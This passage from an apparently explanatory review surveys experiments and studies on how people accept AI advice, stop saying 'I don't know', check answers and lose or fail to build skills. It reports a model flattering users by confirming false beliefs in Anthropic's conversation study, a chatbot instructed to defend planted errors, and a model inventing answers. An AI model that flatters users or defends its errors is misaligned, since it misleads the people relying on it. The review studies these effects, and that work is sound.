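The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some of its participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table gives the share of the chatbot's answers that people adopted after opening the chatbot.

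| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Third, money and feedback | 92% | 58% |

People who checked carefully would follow a much larger share of the right advice than of the wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, this gap was wide only when participants had money at stake and also received feedback. Those participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, about twice the rate of the comparison group. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

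Money and feedback made people reason better with or without the chatbot, but wrong advice still lowered their scores as much as before. Each participant in the third experiment also did one puzzle without the chatbot. The rewarded group solved 64% of these unaided puzzles but only 46% of the puzzles with wrong advice, a gap of 19 points. In the unrewarded group the figures were 42% and 31%, a gap of 12 points.

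### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers but did not measure whether people would decline to answer, which is often the best response to a question one knows little about. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* or the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a model trained mainly on online text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. In the first experiment, Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. In the later experiments, they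 saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and the researchers counted either as suspending judgement.

| Study | Money at stake | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
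| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped suspending judgement. They answered more questions and got fewer of them right. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results, and the effect was about the same as when people had to ask for the advice.

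Study 2 also measured confidence. When people had no AI and no money at stake, their average confidence was 30 out of 100 and they got 28% of the questions right, so on average they had a realistic idea of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence rose to 76 while the share of correct answers fell to 10%.

When nothing was at stake, guessing was no worse than leaving a blank, so it was reasonable to type in the chatbot's answer. Studies 2 to 4 therefore put money at stake for half of the participants. They earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for "I don't know". Answering therefore made money on average only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. In Study 2, people without AI lost about 7 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI lost about 38 cents, because they got four in five questions wrong and almost never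 said "I don't know".

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would make people more willing to suspend judgement, but that this effect would be smaller when AI was available, because a fluent answer would be hard to resist. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, for instance, money raised suspension by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Money slightly increased suspension and AI greatly reduced it, but AI did not noticeably change the effect of money.

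That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In Study 3, the financial incentive raised suspension more than fourfold among people with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%, and by little more than a quarter among people without it. In proportional terms, the incentive worked better with AI, the opposite of the prediction. Even with the incentive, suspension among people with AI stayed far below the level among people without it.

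Money also made people ask for advice less often, 4.9 times in six questions rather than 5.4 in Study 2, and those with AI got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues take this as a sign that AI changes people's willingness to judge for themselves but not their ability to. That interpretation fits the evidence, but the researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from web searches.

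### Is accepting the advice a mistake?

It is sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 out of 100 questions of some kind, and a user working alone would correctly answer 30. The user does far better by accepting every answer, and saves the time of checking. But an experimenter who looked only at the five wrong answers would see a person who never catches an error. Acceptance alone therefore does not show weak judgement, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

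Marcoccia and colleagues try to rule out this objection by using questions the model usually got wrong. They argue that delegating to an unreliable tool cannot be efficient, so the collapse in suspension must have another cause. But whether a decision is reasonable depends on what the person could have known. The participants did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions it was likely to get wrong, and nobody told them when an answer was wrong. Someone who had found chatbots reliable could reasonably have expected the same here. Even the confidence rating of 76 would have been about right for an adviser that was correct three times in four.

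The film experiments show that people accepted wrong advice when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", but not that they were foolish to accept it. Two results do suggest some carelessness. If participants had simply judged the chatbot more reliable than themselves, money should have led them to consult it more, but they consulted it less. The share of correct answers also fell by more than half, so participants gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

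But part of that fall may come from the marking. "A car" counted as an acceptable answer to the question about which vehicle a character drives, and green, brown or blue were all acceptable for the turtle's colour. A person guessing alone could score with a vague answer, while the chatbot gave specific invented ones, such as an Alfa Romeo. One of the chatbot's supposedly wrong answers, a green turtle, was also marked as acceptable. The chatbot had 18 stored answers, so a participant who copied every one would have got about 6% right on average from that answer alone. In Study 4, people with AI and no money at stake scored 7%, about what near-total copying would produce.

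The puzzle experiments are less open to the objection. Participants could verify a puzzle's answer without outside information, whereas a person who has never seen a film can only trust the chatbot or decline. The feedback in the third experiment also gave participants direct evidence that the chatbot was often wrong. They still followed 58% of its wrong advice with money at stake, which is hard to explain by a reasonable belief in its reliability.

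But Shaw and Nave's figures also partly support the objection. In the second experiment's group without a time limit, people solved 51.9% of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 46.9% without it. So a chatbot that was wrong about half the time left people slightly better off on average, because right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. The advantage disappeared only among those who received money and feedback, who solved 63% with the chatbot available and 64% without it. Relying on even a poor adviser may be reasonable for someone who finds the puzzles hard. How accurate the adviser must be for reliance to help depends on how well the person would do alone.

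The experiments also don't measure how often models are wrong, only what people do when they are, because the questions were chosen to defeat a model or the model was instructed to fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed the vehicle question but often answered the others correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether suspension falls as far when the advice is usually correct. If the model were reliable, a fall would be welcome, because people would be answering questions they could now answer correctly.

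Both sets of experiments support the weak form of the dependence thesis, that people accept a model's errors because they do not check. They offer little support for the strong form, that dependence causes a lasting loss of skill. Participants spent a few minutes with a chatbot, and none of the researchers tested whether they reasoned less well afterwards.

### Checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Each described up to three tasks they had used AI for, such as preparing a specification for a client or summarising a letter, and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%.

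When they described how they checked answers, 125 of the 319 mentioned objective tests, such as running code or comparing a text with a client's requirements, and 114 mentioned comparing the answer with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned opening the sources that the tool had cited. People described their checks in their own words, so some may have checked in ways they did not mention.

The 59% is probably too high an estimate of how often people check. Lee and colleagues explained critical thinking to participants beforehand and gave examples such as verifying a code snippet, which may have prompted them to remember doing it. People also tend to report behaviour that reflects well on them. And the survey's definition of critical thinking includes setting a goal or rewording a request, neither of which is checking.

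The other 41% should not count as failures either. Some participants said they relied on AI for routine or low-stakes work. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an answer unedited may have thought carefully before deciding it needed no changes. A survey cannot distinguish that person from one who barely read the answer.

### Handing over judgement in private conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the problems of memory and self-flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

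They looked for three things that could leave a person "disempowered". *Reality distortion* means a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. *Value judgement distortion* means the user hands moral judgements to the model, for instance by asking whether a partner is a bad person. *Action distortion* means the user hands over decisions or actions that should reflect their own values, such as what to write to an estranged relative. One Claude model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, including most technical work. A stronger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each distortion. No researcher read users' conversations without permission.

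The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic gives as "roughly 1 in 1,300", and severe potential for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion was much more common on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in fewer than 1% of those on software, which made up some 40% of all use.

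These results measure potential harm. When a user asked for a breakup message and got a complete script, the researchers could not see whether the user sent it, rewrote it or threw it away. They found explicit signs of actual harm less often. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief, and often acting on it, and 0.018% showed a user regretting an action taken on the model's advice. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret such a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

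These low rates don't show that people nearly always check. The experiments measured how people responded to a wrong answer, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted signs of distortion across all conversations, most of which gave little opportunity for it. Someone who copied a wrong registration deadline without checking would probably not appear in their severe categories, even though a false date can do harm.

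The study is more useful as evidence of how false beliefs arise. In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and the model rarely invented something outright. Users often asked for confirmation, got it and built further on it. The model still made a false statement, but the falsehood came from the user. Better recall of facts would do little to prevent this, because the model's main fault is that it doesn't disagree. The users' behavior resembles cognitive surrender, except that they were accepting answers they wanted to hear.

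Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when the user had come to regret an action, but stayed above it when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user did not know it was false. Distortion potential in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The people who choose to rate conversations may have changed over that year, so the rise does not prove that users in general were handing over more of their judgement.

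Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as harmful. A patient who follows a doctor's advice has given up some control, but for good reason. In their view, deference does harm only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that do not fit the person's own values. That standard is hard to apply to transcripts, because a person's values are seldom clear from them.

### Who checks more, and when

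Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of whether people check a model's answers. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to adopt its errors. Similarly, workers in the survey who had more confidence in AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey cannot establish whether confidence in one's own skill leads to checking or frequent checking makes people confident.

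Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. But in the second experiment, neither trait significantly predicted whether people followed the chatbot after opening it. About a third of the participants in that experiment used the chatbot once or never, and its errors did not significantly affect their accuracy.

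Time affects how well people check. People under the 30-second limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved only 12% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 20% for people with no limit. Workers in the survey also said they did not think critically because they lacked time or believed checking was not part of their job. Others said they could not improve an answer on an unfamiliar subject. People may therefore be worst at checking answers outside their own field, where they have most reason to ask for help. The workers were more careful when they wanted to produce good work, avoid a bad outcome or build a skill.

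Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what careful users do differently. They gave 77 people three tasks to do with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension logged every click, scroll and paste. They grouped similar stretches of behaviour and compared them with the number of errors in each person's finished work. For the ranking task, they instead used how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

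On the summary and trip-planning tasks, people who let few errors through often read the task closely before turning to the chatbot. One of them started with a rough idea of what to write and adapted the chatbot's text to it. While planning the trip, careful users pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the text. Those who let many errors through pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little. The sample was small, and the time limit was too tight for people to finish without the chatbot, so the study shows that these habits accompany overreliance but doesn't prove that they cause it.

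Some people who ended up relying heavily on the chatbot in the ranking task first paused and asked it a follow-up question, then accepted its answer. They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they checked with the same chatbot that had made the error, and Liu and colleagues had instructed it to defend its mistakes with plausible reasons.

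## Do people lose the skills they hand to a model?

People usually have to redo part of a task to check a model's answer, for example by working a sum again or reading through the code. If using models weakens their ability to do the task themselves, they will catch fewer errors even when they try. The experiments on wrong advice were too short to test whether this ability weakens. Other researchers have tested it by taking the model away and measuring how well people do without it.

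The evidence bears on three claims. People may do worse in the minutes after they lose access to a model. Learners may never acquire a skill because the model did their practice for them. And people who already have a skill may lose it through disuse. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for experts who get worse, and "never-skilling" for novices who never get good.

To show that AI stopped someone learning, a researcher needs to compare them with a similar learner who practised without it, while showing that a skill decayed requires knowing how good the person was before. The strong form of the dependence thesis is that judgement would decay even if models were always right. Supporting it requires evidence of failed learning or of decay, because a dip in performance that passed within the hour would hardly matter.

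### The first minutes without the model

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Two used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college entrance exam. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Sessions took about 15 minutes. Pay did not depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

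| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is the least trustworthy number in the table. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could not do fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so weak students were probably removed mainly from the group without AI. If everyone who was dropped had failed all three final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption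 is extreme, but these exclusions alone could have produced the gap.

Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved none. This removed similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. The group without AI also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the final problems. The gap shrank to 6 points, or roughly one fewer correct answer for every six people. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance in so large a sample (p = 0.019), but chance could easily explain the rise in skipping from 7% to 10% (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, which was much smaller.

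People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mostly took answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may reflect differences between the people rather than the effects of taking answers or hints. The 12% who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% of the group without access. Both groups worked without AI, so it cannot explain the difference. People who chose not to use the chatbot were probably more motivated or better at fractions, and people who asked for hints may have been too. The groups did not differ significantly on three easy problems at the start, but those are a poor measure of motivation.

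Even the 6-point gap may reflect missed practice rather than a lost ability. Before the final problems, people without the chatbot had just worked through eleven fraction problems themselves, while many of those with it had worked through few. Another possible cause, which Liu and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that people get used to tasks taking seconds and then find unaided work more of an effort. The researchers also don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

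Evidence from workplaces suggests that people don't lose these skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that when a call centre's AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned something from the assistant. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky in which junior software developers did better after losing access to AI. If so, the tool had been hindering their work, but they recovered as soon as it was gone.

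### What learners miss when a model does the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence on learning, a field experiment in Turkish high schools. Nearly 1,000 mathematics students practised in one of three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. One group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a tutor version, built with teachers' input, that gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

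KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. These are relative figures, so if the textbook group had averaged 60% on the test, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50%. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group but did no better or worse on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much both chatbot groups had learned.

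Adults learning a skill for work can have the same trouble. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells a coding assistant. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster, because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

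The largest gap was on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that people without AI had to fix by themselves. In the AI group, the twelve people who let the assistant write or repair most of their code averaged below 40%. Another twelve, who asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. The contrast is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted these people into six patterns of use with two to seven people in each, and people had again chosen their own pattern. Everyone had also been told to work as fast as possible, which a careful learner would not do with a new tool.

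Programmers increasingly use *coding agents*, programs that edit the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent group built a more accurate game in less time, but scored much lower on questions about what their own code contained and did.

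The students then had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. After adjusting for that difference, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse. The study measured how well students understood one program, not whether they had become worse programmers. But people need to understand a program to notice errors in it.

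*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested 124 people on puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. For twenty minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI, which was never wrong, where one object belonged. Each request lowered their score, by less in one group than in the other. In a final test without the AI, all three groups placed objects equally accurately. But the group with the smaller penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for the group that had never had help and 87 seconds for the group with the larger penalty, so access alone did not slow people down. Across participants, the number of requests did not predict how much someone improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did.

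Liu and colleagues' chatbot also had the correct answers. False statements therefore cannot explain the results of either experiment, so both experiments are useful tests of the strong thesis. They support it only on a small scale. In experiments lasting an hour or less, people who let an accurate assistant do the work benefited somewhat less from the practice.

### Ten years of mathematics practice

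*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in a decade of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The records do not show who used AI, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem requires reading and manipulating a plot on the screen, which is much harder to hand over. A change in the students, the teaching or the platform should affect both kinds of problem, while chatbots should mainly affect word problems.

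From 2015 to late 2022, the time students spent on word problems and graph problems moved roughly in parallel. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, time on graph problems stayed stable, while time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. The researchers detected no fall in fifth grade, where children are about ten and have less freedom to use a chatbot.

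Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had become quicker at word problems, perhaps because a chatbot had explained them well. They used the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student may take. Some students take it at home and others under supervision at a testing centre. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students spent 11.6% less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Supervised students showed no change, but they would have sped up too if students had really become quicker at word problems.

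The researchers then tested whether students still knew the material, using 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision to randomly assigned questions. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall would take a student from a 70% chance of being right to about 64%.

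The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.98 times the original odds, so the student's 70% could have fallen to 57% or barely moved. The result also depends somewhat on the assumption that the effect grew steadily. When the researchers instead assumed a single drop after ChatGPT's release, which fitted the data almost as well, the estimated fall was 18% and could plausibly have been due to chance. The retention records begin only in mid-2020, so the "before" period is largely pandemic schooling.

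On unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Little except outside help seems likely to raise scores at home and lower them in a testing centre, so there is a good case that students were using AI on the test. The case that AI made them learn less is weaker, because the study-time and test records come from different groups of students, and nobody can link one student's copied homework to a failed question. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also describe the pattern as cognitive surrender on the scale of a population. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The findings are unflattering to the company, since they imply that its platform credits students with knowledge they don't have.

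Yao's own study found a much smaller effect among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Using records from 2018 to 2025, Yao looked for a pattern of behaviour that suggests AI use, which includes solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users with a noticeably stronger pattern gained about 6% less in skill rating than average after ChatGPT's release. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a shift towards the pattern was associated with better team scores. Yao thinks that the elite programmers use AI to support their practice and the others use it to avoid practising. But the pattern is only an indirect sign of AI use, since a programmer who improves without AI will also solve more problems at the first attempt.

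### Trials in which learners gained

Ordinary chatbots do not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use ChatGPT, with no special instructions or safeguards. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged about 56%. On a longer test a week later, their advantage was at least as large.

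Two proctors in each room watched for cheating, and during the tests they found more of it among students who had been allowed to use AI earlier. If many of them cheated, cheating would explain some of their advantage. Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem in two pilot studies, where a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In their main study, they relied on screen recordings to prevent this. Participants can break the rules in any experiment that compares people with and without AI, and the risk is highest online.

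Students at Middlebury mostly used ChatGPT to explain difficult ideas (44%) or summarise readings (23%), and only 16% had it draft text. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% mainly used the model to get answers. This difference in use may explain the opposite results, but so may the difference in tasks. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, which a good explanation can convey, while Liu and colleagues tested a procedure that people learn by doing. Even for knowledge, the results are mixed. Yao cites experiments by Melumad and Yun in which people who read a model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

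Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested help text written in advance, which can explain a step but, unlike a chatbot, can't be asked to do the rest of the assignment. They randomly assigned 274 people to work on algebra or statistics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than the group with no help, although its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human help.

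Some trials found no effect, or different effects on different people. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) reports that access to a code generator did not harm learning in a study of 69 people aged 10 to 17. Yao also describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. An average effect of zero can therefore include both people who learned faster with AI and people who relied on it instead of learning.

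*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of trials in universities, found no reliable difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the more accurate ChatGPT-4. The paper suggests that teaching tasks rarely needed the newer model's abilities. If this holds for later models, making them more accurate will do little to either solve or worsen the learning problem.

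Together, the trials give good evidence that people learn less when a model does the work they would have learned from, and nearly as good evidence that they can learn more when it explains things. They do not show which is more common in ordinary life. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data in general have the same limit, because companies' records of how people use AI do not show what those people can do without it, and experiments measure that only in small and unusual groups.

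### Losing a skill one already has

There is much less evidence that people lose skills they already have. The most cited study concerns *colonoscopy*, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their hospitals introduced an AI tool to help spot adenomas. Yao reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. That difference of six patients in every hundred is large because a missed adenoma may become cancer.

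The study was observational, however, and comparing two periods cannot isolate the effect of AI. Doctors may have been busier in the second period or seen different patients. If they tended to reserve the AI for higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find, and the rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skills had not changed. Contractor and Reyes describe the findings as "consistent with deskilling", which is about as strong a claim as the findings support.

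*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested how well 67 people could tell real captioned news pictures from fake ones in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points.

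In the main result, people's accuracy on the new items straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all the decline came from people mistaking fakes for real items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, is a better test of lasting loss. It fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the evidence for any lasting change is weak. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions and that fatigue may have caused some of the decline.

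The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could have caused the decline. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. Rani and colleagues sorted the remaining 67 by how their comments changed, and classed 14 as developing a dependency. One of them wrote of the chatbot's checks: "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process." The paper quotes the same participant as an example of growing scepticism towards AI, which suggests that the classification was not very reliable. The study does give good evidence that four weeks of accurate corrections did not make people better at spotting fakes.

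Two other papers from 2025 are often cited in discussions of AI and thinking. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues studied people writing essays with an AI assistant and warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples, in which a few unusual participants can change the result. Also, a person who puts less effort into an essay while a machine writes it has not necessarily become less able to write one. Gerlich surveyed people and found that those who used AI more often had weaker critical thinking and handed over more mental tasks. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether AI weakened their thinking or whether people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

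Skill decay is also harder to study than failure to learn. An experiment on learning can finish in an afternoon, but a skill that took ten years to build may take years to fade. Few people would agree to give up AI for that long to serve as a comparison group. We can therefore infer little from the shortage of evidence about whether decay happens.

### When is a lost skill a harm?

Slower mental arithmetic is the usual example of a harmless loss. A calculator is reliable, and it does only a narrow part of the work. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that a student who uses one still has to decide what to multiply and judge whether the result makes sense, while a student who pastes a whole word problem into a chatbot hands over those decisions too. They also argue that calculators brought no decline in knowledge like the one they found, but they did not measure this.

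Calculators can still harm people who have not yet learned arithmetic. An adult who has forgotten how to add fractions has lost very little, but a child who never learns will struggle with algebra and other later subjects that build on fractions. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, where the tasks may look like ones that people could safely leave to a machine.

This kind of loss has precedents in skilled work. Yao recounts Beane's finding that when hospitals brought in surgical robots, the expert at the console could do most of the operation without a trainee's help. Experienced surgeons kept their skill, but trainees lost the usual way of acquiring it. Chess computers had a better effect because they replaced the opponent, so players still had to think about every move. Players who trained with one gained about 11 rating points a year, according to research by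 Gaessler and Piezunka that Yao cites.

Navigation aids are a useful comparison because, like chatbots, they can take over a whole task. A driver who always follows the phone's directions may never learn the layout of the city. This rarely matters, since the phone is nearly always there and its mistakes are usually obvious once the road ends or the building is the wrong one. It matters a great deal to a hiker whose battery dies on a mountain. For most drivers, the loss creates a small risk that they could reduce by carrying a map, and it would be odd to call it a serious harm.

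Like the phone, a language model is easily available, but its mistakes are harder to see. An invented quotation looks like a real one, and code with a security hole may run perfectly for years. Noticing such errors often takes the same skill that the model has replaced, so Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging is more worrying than a similar gap in remembering the names of commands, which anyone can look up. Losing the ability to write routine code is like losing mental arithmetic, but a programmer who can no longer tell whether code works has no defence against the model's errors.

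The colonoscopy figures are harder to judge. If the AI tool finds more adenomas than an unaided doctor and is always switched on, patients are better off even if doctors get worse at finding adenomas on their own. But Budzyń and colleagues counted patients whose doctors examined them without the tool. If AI did cause the fall in detection, some of those patients went home with growths that doctors would have found a few months earlier, before they began using the tool. Whether the loss of skill harms patients overall depends on how often doctors work without AI and how much it helps when they have it.

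The harm also depends on how easily people can relearn a skill. Rani and colleagues note that research on other mental aids is mixed, with some skills recovering once people stop using the aid and others remaining weaker. People can easily relearn fractions, but an experienced doctor would probably find it harder to relearn how to spot an adenoma, and a hospital might not discover the loss until the tool failed.

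Most of these harms would shrink if models were always right and always available, and Yao accepts that routine skill loss would then look harmless. But children would still need fractions to learn algebra, and people would still have to make life choices that have no correct answer. The strong dependence thesis is most plausible for these choices, but nobody has measured whether people who ask a model what to do with their lives become worse at deciding for themselves. Researchers have so far tested fractions, computer code, adenomas and news pictures.

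## Does a more accurate model make its remaining errors more dangerous?

Stein's idea of learned carelessness implies that a more accurate model could do more harm than a less accurate one. Whether it does depends on how quickly users' checking declines compared with the model's errors.

### Counting uncaught errors

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past everyone:

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − c)

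Here N is the number of answers people use, e is the model's error rate and c is the catch rate. Multiplying the result by the average damage per uncaught error gives the expected harm.

Suppose people use 1,000 answers from the model in the earlier example, which is wrong 10% of the time, and catch 60% of its errors. A newer model is wrong 2% of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch 10% of its errors.

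| Situation | Answers used | Wrong | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Newer model, less checking | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Newer model, less checking, three times the use | 3,000 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

Each of the newer model's errors is more dangerous, because the user has a 90% chance of missing it, up from 40%. But the newer model makes so few errors that the number of uncaught errors still falls by more than half. It exceeds the original 40 only when use also triples.

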